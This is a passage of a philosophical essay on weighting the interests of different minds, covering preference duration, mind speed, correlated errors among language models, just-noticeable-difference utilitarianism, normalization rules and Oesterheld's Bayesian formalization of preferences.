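Duration raises the same problem. Tomasik compares a being that has one steady preference throughout a life of a billion years with another that comes into existence, has a similar preference satisfied, and disappears after a millisecond. If each preference counts once, satisfying one is as important as satisfying the other. Tomasik thinks the extra duration should count, and proposes adding up "agent-moments", the moments at which an agent holds the preference. If each moment lasts a millisecond, the long-lived being's preference would count about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as much.

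Part of the reason is again that space may be infinite. If random arrangements of matter will hold every possible preference somewhere, we learn nothing by asking whether anyone holds a given one, but the number of moments that contain it can still vary.

To count the moments, we have to decide when a preference has changed. Suppose a boy wants to be a paleontologist but grows up to choose another career. Tomasik argues that this need not betray the boy, because the boy was predicting what he would enjoy. His idealized preference, roughly what he would want if he were wiser and better informed, was to do what made him happy, and the man still has that preference. On this view, moments from both boyhood and adulthood count toward one long-lasting preference. If the man had truly different values, his preferences and the boy's would count separately.

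Tomasik admits that the proposal can favor the old over the young, which is an awkward result. Suppose a woman of 80 has wanted a happy old age since she was 30, and a man of 20 has wanted a happy youth since he was 15. Her preference has lasted 50 years and his 5, so helping her would count ten times as much, even if both want help equally badly now.

One solution is to include the preferences that the man will later have about his youth. If he lives to 80 and always wishes that his youth had been happy, his preference will have lasted 65 years. If the woman lives to 90, hers will have lasted 60. This reverses the order, but only because of guesses about when they will die. The solution also means that people's past and future preferences count in decisions they make now. Someone who resolved last month to exercise three times a week may no longer care about it, and Tomasik notes that the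 current self ordinarily decides whether to honor the wishes of past and future selves.

If minds are weighted by the evidence behind their judgments, duration matters much less. A belief that someone has held for fifty years is no better supported than one they formed yesterday from the same information. The older belief should get extra weight only if those years gave the person chances to discover that it was wrong.

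### Preferences that nobody is thinking about

You would probably prefer not to be held upside down by an elephant's trunk, though you may never have thought about it. Tomasik calls this a passive preference, as opposed to an active one, which someone currently feels. A person seems to have infinitely many passive preferences at any moment, since avoiding the elephant on a Monday and avoiding it on a Tuesday could be separate preferences. If they all count, the number of judgments a mind makes has no definite value, and count weighting can't assign that mind a weight.

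Tomasik wonders whether most passive preferences reduce to a few basic ones, such as not being injured or frightened. The number of preferences would then be finite, but it would depend on how finely someone divides the basic ones.

Another option is to count only active preferences about one's current state. This is close to counting pleasures and pains, which are easier to count because they matter only while someone feels them. Tomasik thinks this option leaves out too much. He wants to actually reduce suffering, not just believe he has, so being fooled would thwart his preference even if he never found out. Preferences can also vary in strength. He always prefers not to be beaten up, but he would prefer it far more strongly during a beating. A sum over moments could weight each moment by the preference's strength at that time, although passive preferences would still need some strength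 when nobody was thinking about them.

### Faster minds

If duration counts, we also need to know how to measure it. In the note to the forum thread, Tomasik suggests that a brain's "clock speed" might affect its weight. Smaller animals would then get somewhat more weight if their brains run faster, though he is unsure how large the effect would be.

Suppose a slow mind in pain judges once per second that it hurts, and a fast mind runs the same process ten times as fast. In an hour of pain, the slow mind makes 3,600 judgments and the fast one makes 36,000. The fast mind therefore suffers ten times as much if we measure suffering by the number of judgments, but the same amount if we measure it in minutes. If the fast mind's pain instead ends after 3,600 judgments, it lasts six minutes. The fast mind then suffers as much as the slow one by number of judgments, but a tenth as much by minutes.

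Counting minutes gives strange results for minds that run on computers. If an operator paused a program for a week in the middle of a pain, the pain would count as a week longer, although the mind would notice nothing. Excluding pauses doesn't fully solve this, because the operator could run the program extremely slowly instead. Counting how long the pain seems to last has problems too. In the same thread, DanielLC imagines a drug that makes people feel that more time has passed without making them think any faster. They would believe they had been in pain for longer, but it is unclear whether they would have suffered more.

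The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between objective and subjective duration as an open question, citing work by Jason Schukraft and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Speed is simpler to handle if minds are weighted by the evidence behind their judgments. A fast mind can check more of its reasoning in an hour, but looking at the same X-ray 36,000 times gives it no evidence beyond what the X-ray shows.

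### How far AI systems share errors

People can easily copy a language model and run it thousands of times, so how much weight to give its repeated opinions is already a practical question. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how often language models make the same errors. They scored the models against answer keys, real outcomes or human ratings, not against moral truth, so the results are only indirect evidence about how independent the models' moral opinions would be.

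Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and collected 2.51 million answers. Runs of the same model can give different answers because each run chooses its words partly at random. But the errors of two such runs had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 runs were equivalent to about 1.1 independent runs. The correlation between different models was 0.591, at which 30 answers would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 runs of one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the runs had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%.

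Averaging left the typical error that a model makes on a particular question, which all its runs share. Discussion didn't remove it either. The members of a team first answered separately, then saw each other's answers and revised their own in two further rounds. The spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed, so their agreement after the debate was poor evidence that they were right.

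If language models could suffer, these numbers would be no reason to count the suffering of 30 runs as that of 1.1 minds.

Using different models helps more than repeating one, but often not by much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

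In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judged which of two responses was better, and their errors were less alike than those of the three models. The table shows how many independent judgments each group of models was worth. The number for the group of three was calculated here from its average correlation.

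| Source | Group | Average error correlation | Independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 runs of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The tasks and the ways of scoring errors differ, so the rows don't show how much any one change would help. Being a copy is a matter of degree. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two models whose training differed only in its random starting point had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. On a set of safety comparisons, which are closer to questions of value, the ten models were worth only 2.9 independent judges. But errors were still judged against human preferences, so a prejudice the models shared with the human raters would not have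 counted as an error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. The paper compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a harder set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

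Taking a vote can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving more weight to the best model would help here, but only if someone knows which model that is.

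It may be easier to find models whose errors differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use patterns in one model's text to shorten another's. They then ran each model five times on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Average agreement was almost the same whether or not two models' texts had similar meanings. A new model that writes differently is therefore likely to add more evidence than one that only expresses different ideas, although even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

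## Putting large and small minds on one scale

The running example assumed that all minds rate options on one scale. Without such a scale, their weights have no definite meaning. Economists can compare the strength of one person's preferences by offering gambles. If Alice thinks tea is exactly as good as a coin flip between coffee and water, tea lies halfway between coffee and water on her scale. But Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that such scales give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

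Comparisons between individuals are hard to avoid. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of collective choice based only on individuals' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Nebel (2024) notes that some methods can meet these conditions if comparisons between individuals are allowed.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each individual ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

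A simple case shows why the utilities add up. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Alice or Bob gets a treat, and each cares only about their own. In a second gamble, the coin decides whether both get a treat or neither does. Alice has a 50% chance of a treat either way, and so does Bob, so both are indifferent between the two gambles and society must be too. That is possible only if giving both a treat is worth as much to society as giving one to Alice alone plus giving one to Bob alone.

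The argument doesn't determine how much Alice's treat is worth compared with Bob's. A society that valued his treat a thousand times as much as hers would also be indifferent between the two gambles. If society favors anything that helps someone and hurts nobody, the weights must be positive, but otherwise they can be anything. The theorem is therefore compatible with giving a human a million times the weight of a snail or giving them equal weight.

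### Counting just-noticeable differences

One way to define the unit is by the limits of perception. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change in how good or bad something is that a mind can detect. In experiments on the senses, psychologists usually set the threshold at the smallest difference that a person identifies correctly 75% of the time.

Edgeworth (1879), in *The Hedonical Calculus*, proposed that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". If one pleasure is twenty increments above zero and another is five, giving one person the first is as good as giving four people the second for the same length of time. Edgeworth offered this as a practical axiom, without proof.

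Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, derived it from the principle that society should prefer a change if at least half of its members prefer the change and none prefer the status quo. (The rule for odd numbers is slightly more complicated.) Because people can't detect very small differences, those who lose a little without noticing don't count as preferring the status quo.

Suppose there are four people, and one unit is the largest change that a person fails to notice. If Alice and Bob each gain slightly more than one unit while Carl and Dana each lose slightly less than one, only Alice and Bob notice, so society should approve. If the gains are slightly less than a unit and the losses slightly more, society should object. So if social welfare has no sudden jumps, gains and losses of exactly one unit must leave it unchanged. Now suppose two such changes happen in a row. Alice and Bob gain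 a unit while Carl and Dana lose one, and then Alice and Carl gain a unit while Bob and Dana lose one. Bob and Carl are back where they started, Alice is two units better off, and Dana is two units worse off. Since social welfare hasn't changed, Alice's two-unit gain must count as much as Dana's two-unit loss.

In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) reach the same conclusion without counting individuals. They start from an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste the difference that one grain of sugar makes to a cup of coffee, yet most people care whether their cup contains one grain or several thousand. The number of noticeable steps between two cups therefore measures how much a person prefers one to the other, and it doesn't depend on the scale we choose for their utility.

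Argenziano and Gilboa's main axiom, Consistency, applies when only one person's goods change. Society should then prefer the change if that person does, and be indifferent if that person can't tell the difference. So one noticeable step up for either Alice or Bob is one step up for society. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that, for outcomes separated by whole numbers of steps, social welfare must be a sum in which each person's utility is divided by their just-noticeable difference. If Alice's just-noticeable difference is 2 on her scale and Bob's is 0.5 on his, a gain of 10 is 5 steps for her and 20 for him.

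They call this weighted utilitarianism, while Ng calls the same result unweighted. In a later reply, Ng explains that the two descriptions differ only in the unit of utility. Anyone who measures utility in noticeable steps from the start can give everyone a weight of 1.

The steps count equally because of the second half of the axiom, which makes society no more sensitive than the person affected. If society gave Alice's steps triple weight, it would be sensitive to differences a third as large as the smallest she can detect. Someone who thinks a snail's smallest noticeable step matters more than a human's will reject this half of the axiom, and the theorem gives them no separate reason to accept it.

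Argenziano and Gilboa criticize Ng's majority principle because it would let society take a cent from one person, who doesn't notice, to give another a gain they do notice. They think this feels like deception. Ng answers that their own formula approves the same transfer if it has no hidden costs. He also points out that Consistency is plausible only if people care only about their own goods. If Bob envies Alice's car, society can't consult Alice alone when deciding whether she should have it. Ng would instead hold everyone else's utility fixed, rather than their goods.

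### Two minds, 100 steps and 10

Suppose a large mind's best outcome is 100 noticeable steps above its worst, and a small mind's is only 10. A policy would raise the large mind from level 40 to level 55 and lower the small mind from level 9 to level 3. Counting steps gives 15 − 6 = +9, so by this method the policy should go ahead, even though the small mind loses more than half of its range from worst to best. Even a fall from the small mind's best outcome to its worst would be outweighed by a gain of 11 steps for the large mind.

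Neither mind strictly fits Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem, which assumes that every individual could always be better or worse off than they are. Real animals probably have a best and a worst outcome. The step count still makes sense for them, but it needs a justification that doesn't depend on the theorem's assumption.

### Should fine discrimination earn priority?

In many cases, the person who notices more has the greater need. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred meters between the parking spot and the door, while other drivers don't. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar's worth of anything. Counting noticeable differences therefore gives the parking spot to the disabled driver and the money to the starving person.

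Argenziano and Gilboa also describe a case where the method seems unfair. A connoisseur and a layperson are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The method gives the connoisseur the better bottle because the connoisseur can detect many steps in quality between the two and the layperson can't. But the connoisseur may have developed a refined palate only by drinking expensive wine for years, in which case the method rewards someone for having been rich.

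They reply that taste can be learned. In a two-period version of their model, drinking good wine in the first period makes a person more sensitive to it in the second. Society may then do best by giving some of the good wine to the layperson now, so that two people can appreciate it later. The case for doing so gets stronger with more future periods.

This reply justifies the layperson's share by what they may later learn, so it gives nothing to someone who can't learn or has little time left, or to a hen whose nervous system will never make finer distinctions. It can also favor people who are already ahead. Edgeworth thought that the most highly evolved people were probably the most capable of improvement, and concluded that "the most advanced should advance most".

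Edgeworth accepted that people with finer feelings should get more. He imagined handing out wealth in small amounts, starting with the people who get the most pleasure from it. Each extra amount gives them less pleasure than the last, so eventually the next one gives more pleasure to people with a smaller capacity for pleasure. Those with the greatest capacity still end up with the most. He used supposed differences in capacity to defend the privileges of humans over animals, of "civilised" people over "savage" ones, and of the upper classes and men. Instead of equal suffrage, he preferred extra votes for people with more capacity for happiness.

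Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, traces these views to Edgeworth's first book (1877). In it, each being's pleasure depends on its resources, multiplied by a capacity that rises with its place in the "order of evolution". Edgeworth wrote that utilitarians had never meant Mr. Pongo, a famous gorilla, to "count for one". Baccini argues that the comparison with a gorilla made unequal weights look like neutral science, and that Edgeworth then applied them to races, sexes and classes. Baccini finds Edgeworth's eugenic views in the structure of the formula from the beginning, though some historians think the formula was harmless and he added those views later.

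The formula doesn't determine who has more capacity, and Edgeworth admitted that some of his applications relied on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences. Someone who counted noticeable steps carefully might find no difference between men and women. But where no one can count them, as with most animals, people may choose numbers that suit them. Edgeworth's theory also limited inequality somewhat. In a famine, he thought, even unequal beings should get equal shares, because no refined pleasure could make up for extreme privation. Although a hundred philosophers would be happier than a hundred capuchin monkeys, he suspected that food for a hundred monkeys would not keep even twenty philosophers alive.

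Another objection is that an animal that notices more differences may only be measuring better, like the extra heat sensors in Tomasik's sketch of a complex brain. If an animal averages n noisy signals with independent errors, the smallest difference it can detect shrinks by a factor of √n. An animal with 100 times as many signals would have ten times as many noticeable steps between no burn and the worst burn. Counting steps would then make the worst burn ten times as bad for that animal, even though both animals might find it equally agonizing.

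The problem is clearest for a creature with only two states, comfort and agony. It can notice nothing in between, so going from comfort to agony is a single step. Someone who counts steps would have to treat this change as no worse than the smallest discomfort a human can feel.

### An equal say for each mind

The main alternative, normalization, rescales each mind's ratings so that every mind has the same total influence. The simplest version, range normalization or the "zero-one rule", sets each mind's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, so one step on the small mind's original scale counts as much as ten on the large mind's. The large mind's rise from 40 to 55 is then a gain of 0.15, and the small mind's fall from 9 to 3 is a loss of 0.6. The total is −0.45, so the policy should be dropped.

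This rule also limits the influence of a utility monster, a being whose preferences are so strong that everyone else should sacrifice everything for it. If we count steps, a mind with a million noticeable steps could outweigh 10,000 of the large minds, but under range normalization it has no more influence than a snail.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that using only the best and worst outcomes gives too much influence to anyone who sees most choices in black and white. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too. For example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory on which all lies are absolutely wrong. The range rule puts one lie at the bottom of the second theory's scale, level with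 ten billion lives of agony on the first. It therefore implies that Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to give each theory, or each mind, the same variance across the possible options. A mind that rates every option the same has no influence on the choice. If we treat a mind's ratings as coordinates, with one axis for each option, we can measure its influence by its distance from the nearest point where all the ratings are equal. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so minds with equal variance have equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't claim that ordinary distance is the only reasonable measure, and using the gap between the best and worst options instead gives range normalization.

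To apply this rule to the two minds, we also need to know how their possible outcomes are distributed. If the outcomes are spread evenly, the standard deviations are about 28.9 steps for the large mind and 2.89 steps for the small one. But the verdict changes if most of the large mind's outcomes are middling, with a standard deviation of 10 steps, and most of the small mind's are close to its best or worst, with a standard deviation of 4.5 steps.

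| Rule | Large mind | Small mind | Total | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count noticeable steps | +15 | −6 | +9 | Accept |
| Equal range | +0.15 | −0.60 | −0.45 | Reject |
| Equal variance, outcomes spread evenly | +0.52 | −2.08 | −1.56 | Reject |
| Equal variance, large mind's outcomes middling and small mind's extreme | +1.50 | −1.33 | +0.17 | Accept |

The totals are in different units, so only their signs can be compared.

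As a compromise, we could scale each mind's ratings from 0 to 1 and then multiply them by its number of steps raised to some power. A power of 0 gives every mind the same range, and a power of 1 gives each mind a range equal to its number of steps. With the square root, the total is (10 × 0.15) − (3.16 × 0.6), or about −0.4, so the policy still fails. It passes only if the power is above about 0.6.

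Every form of normalization needs a list of the outcomes that count as possible. If the list contains only the options in the current decision, each mind has the same influence over every choice, however little it cares. With just two options, every mind that prefers one of them gets a full vote, so the rule becomes majority voting. Three minds that rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalize over all the choices one might face, which avoids such cycles and lets some decisions matter more to one mind than to another. But a hen's scale then depends on the best and worst lives a hen could have, which are hard to know.

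One could also object that theories shouldn't have an equal say, because some imply that more is at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this objection and note that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Fairness is therefore a better reason to normalize people's preferences than to normalize moral theories. But it doesn't show that two minds with equal ranges have equal amounts at stake. A person could accept the rule as a fair way to share influence and still believe that one mind suffers far more than the other.

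### Harry the human and Sam the snail

The Reducing Suffering essay illustrates the appeal of relative scales with a story. Harry is doing jumping jacks to music when his knee starts to hurt. His brain receives 500 pain signals and generates 500 "I like this" signals, and he wonders whether to stop. A minute later, the pain signals have dropped to 50, so he decides his knee doesn't really hurt anymore and carries on. Sam, a snail, is crawling toward something he finds sexually arousing, with 5 "I like this" signals. When he reaches it, an experimenter gives him a shock that produces 50 pain signals, and he recoils immediately.

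Both animals have 50 pain signals, but these make up about 9% of Harry's signals and 91% of Sam's. Harry barely notices the pain, while for Sam it may be one of the worst pains in recent memory. If we counted signals, as in Tomasik's elections among neurons, the two pains would be equally bad.

Carl Shulman replied that if all Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, he could still make choices, though he would lose some fine distinctions because the smallest feelings would become imperceptible. But he could remember the old experiences and say they had been stronger, richer and more morally noteworthy. This suggests that the absolute strength of the signals matters. Tomasik answered that Harry would still be comparing the new feelings with his own starting point. If Sam's feelings became ten times weaker, he too would say the old ones had been stronger.

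Tomasik's answer shows that we can't use memory to compare Harry's feelings with Sam's. But Shulman's case is still a problem for range normalization. If we set Harry's scale by the feelings he can have now, dimming them all makes no difference, and a stubbed toe counts as much as before even though Harry says it hurts less. We could include the feelings he remembers in his range, but this wouldn't help with someone whose feelings had been dim from birth. If we count noticeable steps instead, the dimming does make a difference, because Harry has fewer of them afterwards.

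### Agents with only two outcomes

Tomasik gives another case against relative scales. One agent's life has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. It prefers 63, so on a scale from 0 to 100, eating 63 gets 100 and eating 62 gets 0. Another agent will either enjoy a fulfilling life or be tortured for days and then killed, and its scale also runs from 0 to 100. The range rule therefore treats losing one cookie as just as bad as the torture. Tomasik rejects this and would weight preferences by their intensity when asking what matters in itself.

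Using variance doesn't help much. If the two cookie outcomes are equally likely, they are 2 standard deviations apart. For a mind whose outcomes are spread evenly, the best and worst are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The cookie would still count 58% as much as that mind's fall from its best outcome to its worst.

The Reducing Suffering essay gives a real example of a system with two outcomes. A branch predictor is a circuit in a computer processor that guesses which way an "if-then" instruction will go, so that the processor can start the next steps early. If we call it a very simple agent with the goal of guessing right, every wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. But a wrong guess seems trivial compared with a lion tearing a conscious zebra to pieces. Variance normalization may give the wrong guess even more weight. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, the gap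 between its two outcomes is about 4.6 standard deviations. If the zebra's possible outcomes are spread evenly, each wrong guess would then count about a third more than the zebra's fall from its best outcome to its worst.

One response is to ignore all agents below some minimum complexity and give the rest equal weight. Tomasik finds this less attractive than a weight that rises gradually, because a cutoff could give one of two almost identical creatures full weight and the other none. Another response is to discount the predictor because it probably has no preferences at all. This reason would not apply to the cookie agent if it were clearly conscious and really wanted the extra cookie.

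Counting noticeable steps gives a better answer about the cookie, which is one step at most. But a wrong guess would also be one step, so a hundred wrong guesses would be as bad as the large mind's fall from its best outcome to its worst. Processors make guesses extremely fast. The step count therefore limits how much a simple agent can matter on one occasion, but not its total across many occasions.

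### Bargaining power

Bargaining theory may seem to avoid the problem of units. In the best-known solution, proposed by John Nash, two parties choose the agreement with the highest product of their gains over having no agreement. Suppose one agreement gives them gains of 2 and 3, and another gives them 1 and 7. The products are 6 and 7, so they choose the second. If the first party's scale is multiplied by ten, the products become 60 and 70, and the choice is the same. If they added the gains instead, the totals would change from 5 and 8 to 23 and 17, which would reverse the choice. Tomasik cites the economist Ken Binmore's point that changing your utility scale doesn't give you more bargaining power, just as changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't make a room warmer.

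The result of a negotiation depends on what happens to each party if they fail to agree. A farmer who reaches no agreement with a hen still owns the hen, so the hen gets nothing unless someone powerful cares about it.

The outcome of a compromise also depends on who takes part. Tomasik imagines a dispute between someone who values untouched nature for itself and someone who wants less wilderness because so many wild animals suffer there. A compromise between the two would fall somewhere between their positions. If the animals that predators eat alive also took part, their preferences would overwhelm those of the conservationist, who might complain that the procedure had been rigged. Bargaining theory can predict what a given group of participants will accept, but it can't determine who should be included.

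Edgeworth saw some value in deferring to power. He wanted a political contract under which the stronger class would have no reason to expect a better deal from another contract. There is good reason to think such a contract would last, but it doesn't follow that the weaker class deserves less.

### The veil of ignorance

The veil of ignorance argument is that people should choose as if they had an equal chance of becoming anyone. Tomasik objected that the chances need not be equal.

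Suppose you could turn out to be either the large mind or the small one, and you accept a scale from 0 to 1 for each. Your chances of being each mind then act exactly as weights, and they determine whether you accept the policy. If the chances are equal, the policy's expected value is (0.5 × 0.15) − (0.5 × 0.6) = −0.225, so you reject it. If they are instead proportional to each mind's number of noticeable steps, you have a 100 in 110 chance of being the large one. The expected value is then about +0.08, so you accept it.

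If someone behind a veil of ignorance, who doesn't know who they will be, treats all the possibilities as equally likely, the weight each mind gets depends on how we list the possibilities. An equal chance of being each individual gives a human and a snail the same weight, while an equal chance of being each neuron, or each moment of experience, gives most of the weight to large brains or long lives. We therefore have to decide what to list before we can use the veil to weight minds.

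The veil also does not solve the problem of units. To choose between Harry's sore knee and Sam's electric shock, you have to know how bad each would be for you if you were that animal. Putting both lives on a scale from 0 to 1 already assumes range normalization, and counting the noticeable steps in each assumes Edgeworth's principle.

Impartiality doesn't require equal weights, and neither does the principle of equal consideration of interests, so a defender of equal chances can't rely on impartiality alone. A rule that counts noticeable steps is also impartial, since it would give a snail as much weight as a human if the snail had as many steps.

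## Weighting by how clearly a system has preferences

Whether a wrong guess matters to a branch predictor depends on whether a circuit can want anything. One approach gives a system more weight the clearer it is that the system has preferences, which avoids the need for a yes-or-no answer.

This approach uses an observer's evidence about what a system prefers. When a hen moves away from a hot lamp, the farmer learns something about what the hen wants. Evidence weighting instead depends on what the hen has learned about whether heat is bad. A farmer can be certain that a rooster wants to attack the dog without taking this as a sign that the attack would be good. Weighting by how clearly a system has preferences fits the constitutive reading, on which preferences make things valuable, so the observer only has to find out which preferences exist.

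### Goals as hypotheses about physical objects

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, turned this idea into a formula. Models such as Harsanyi's start with a list of individuals and their utilities, but a physical description of the world doesn't include one. Oesterheld therefore starts with a cellular automaton, a simple model world made of cells. Each cell is in one of a finite number of states, and a fixed rule determines the world's next state from its current one. A structure is any finite set of cells and their states, so it could be an animal, a rock, or half a rock and some air.

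The formula uses these symbols:

- str@i means that the structure str exists at time step i.
- h is the history of the world, or everything that ever happens in it.
- u is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history.
- P(u) is the prior, or how plausible u is as a goal before anyone looks at the structure.
- P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would pick str at step i.
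- P(str@i) is the sum of P(str@i | u) × P(u) over all utility functions.

Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability that u is the structure's goal:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

A purely physical world contains structures but no separate facts about their "true intentions". Oesterheld therefore treats "u is this structure's goal" as equivalent to "someone who wanted to maximize u chose this structure". An archaeologist reasons in much the same way when inferring a tool's purpose from its shape.

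A structure gets a higher posterior if it is well suited to u, unless many other structures would serve u just as well. For example, entropy, roughly the disorder in the world, rises whether or not a particular rock exists, so its rise is not evidence that the rock wants it. The prior also penalizes complicated goals, such as wanting everything to happen exactly as it happens to this rock.

A structure's welfare is the average of u(h) over all utility functions, weighted by their posteriors. Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step:

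Total = Σᵢ Σ_str Σᵤ P(u | str@i) × u(h)

A preference that lasts twice as long therefore counts about twice as much, as it does when Tomasik adds up agent-moments.

### A thermostat and a mouse

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about a structure, that it wants warmth and that it doesn't care. The second is a utility function that assigns the same number to every history, so it never affects a choice. The posterior probabilities of a structure's possible utility functions add up to 1, and Oesterheld expects meaningless structures to have most of that probability on constant functions like this one.

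Suppose the prior probability that a system wants warmth is 1%. A thermostat can only switch a heater on and off, so suppose that someone who wanted warmth would be 10 times as likely to do this as someone who didn't care. A mouse builds a nest, huddles with other mice and shivers, so let its ratio be 10,000. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by these ratios gives a probability of wanting warmth of about 9.2% for the thermostat and 99.0% for the mouse. If a cold night has a utility of −1 for anything that wants warmth, its expected utility is about −0.092 for the thermostat and −0.990 for the mouse. Eleven cold thermostats would then outweigh one cold mouse.

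Even 9% might be too low under Oesterheld's definition. An engineer chose the thermostat's design to keep rooms warm, which is almost exactly what the definition requires. The thermostat could therefore count as having the engineer's goal under the formula, although only the engineer may care whether the rooms are warm.

More observation sharpens the posterior but can't push it above 1. Suppose the odds that an animal wants warmth start at 1 to 100, and each independent sign multiplies them by 10. One sign gives a weight of 0.09, two give 0.50 and four give 0.99. Four more signs raise the weight by only about 1%, whereas weighting by the number of signs would double it. This method therefore gives almost equal weight to animals with obvious preferences. In the running example, if the large mind certainly has its preference and each small mind has a 99% chance of having one, the sum is 0.2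 − (400 × 0.99 × 0.4), or about −158, so option B wins easily.

The ceiling depends on Oesterheld treating utility functions as competing hypotheses, only one of which can be right. He also mentions an alternative in which a structure can have several utility functions at once, as a patient can have several diseases. The posterior of each would still be at most 1, but a mind with a thousand clear preferences could have a total weight of 1,000, much as it would under count weighting.

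Oesterheld's *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* changes the formula so that welfare depends on how well an agent believes its preferences are satisfied. It replaces u(h) with the value of u one would expect given the information in the agent's physical state. Anna, for example, cares most about protecting the environment, and her memories of articles, statistics and a trip to the Arctic suggest that it is in bad shape, so she is unhappy. The formula now contains two kinds of evidence, neither of which is evidence that protecting the environment is good. The posterior reflects an observer's evidence about what Anna wants, and her memories are her own evidence about the state of the environment.

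Inferring beliefs from a brain in this way assumes that people use all the information they have. Oesterheld imagines Bob, who knows statistics that imply a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash next year but thinks the chance is 0.0001%. The formula would overstate how worried he is.

### Priors and very simple systems

Oesterheld accepts that the prior over goals is ultimately subjective. One option is to assign lower probability to goals that take a longer computer program to describe. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, and the length of a program depends on the programming language.

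The choice matters a great deal for the thermostat. The table keeps the ratios of 10 and 10,000 and changes only the prior.

| Prior for wanting warmth | Thermostat's weight | Mouse's weight | Thermostats equal to one mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.99 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.50 | 500 |

Someone who started with the lowest prior could watch the mouse for longer and soon become almost certain that it wants warmth. Watching the thermostat for longer wouldn't help, because it does only one thing. The prior therefore has the most lasting influence on the weights of simple systems, which are also the most numerous.

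Tomasik discusses a related method in an essay about interpreting physical systems as minds, on the website Reducing Suffering. He would consider many interpretations of what a system is computing and weight each by its plausibility. A falling ball, for example, fits a crude definition of reinforcement, since it keeps doing what it was doing and does it faster. Strongly preferring simple interpretations gives more weight to tiny computations like this one, which occur everywhere in physics.

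Using Bayes' theorem creates the opposite risk. The interpretation that best fits the data predicts every detail of the system. Tomasik suspects that as data accumulate, the posterior may concentrate on the laws of physics, which describe the atoms in a mouse but not what the mouse wants.

Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total, and notes that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Tomasik argued that things that barely fit a concept can matter to someone maximizing a sum if there are enough of them. If an electron had a weight of one in a billion, the roughly 10²⁸ electrons in a human body would outweigh the person by a factor of about 10¹⁹. Luke Muehlhauser suggested that, by this reasoning, everything is an example of everything else to some tiny degree, so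 calling electrons conscious is uninformative.

### Counting one mouse many times

The ceiling of 1 applies to each structure, not to each animal, and Oesterheld's sum includes every finite set of cells. Suppose a mouse occupies 1,000 cells, and we could leave out any one or two of them and the rest would still clearly want warmth. The sum then counts the mouse 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501 times. An animal with 2,000 cells and the same tolerance would count about 2 million times, four times as much as the mouse.

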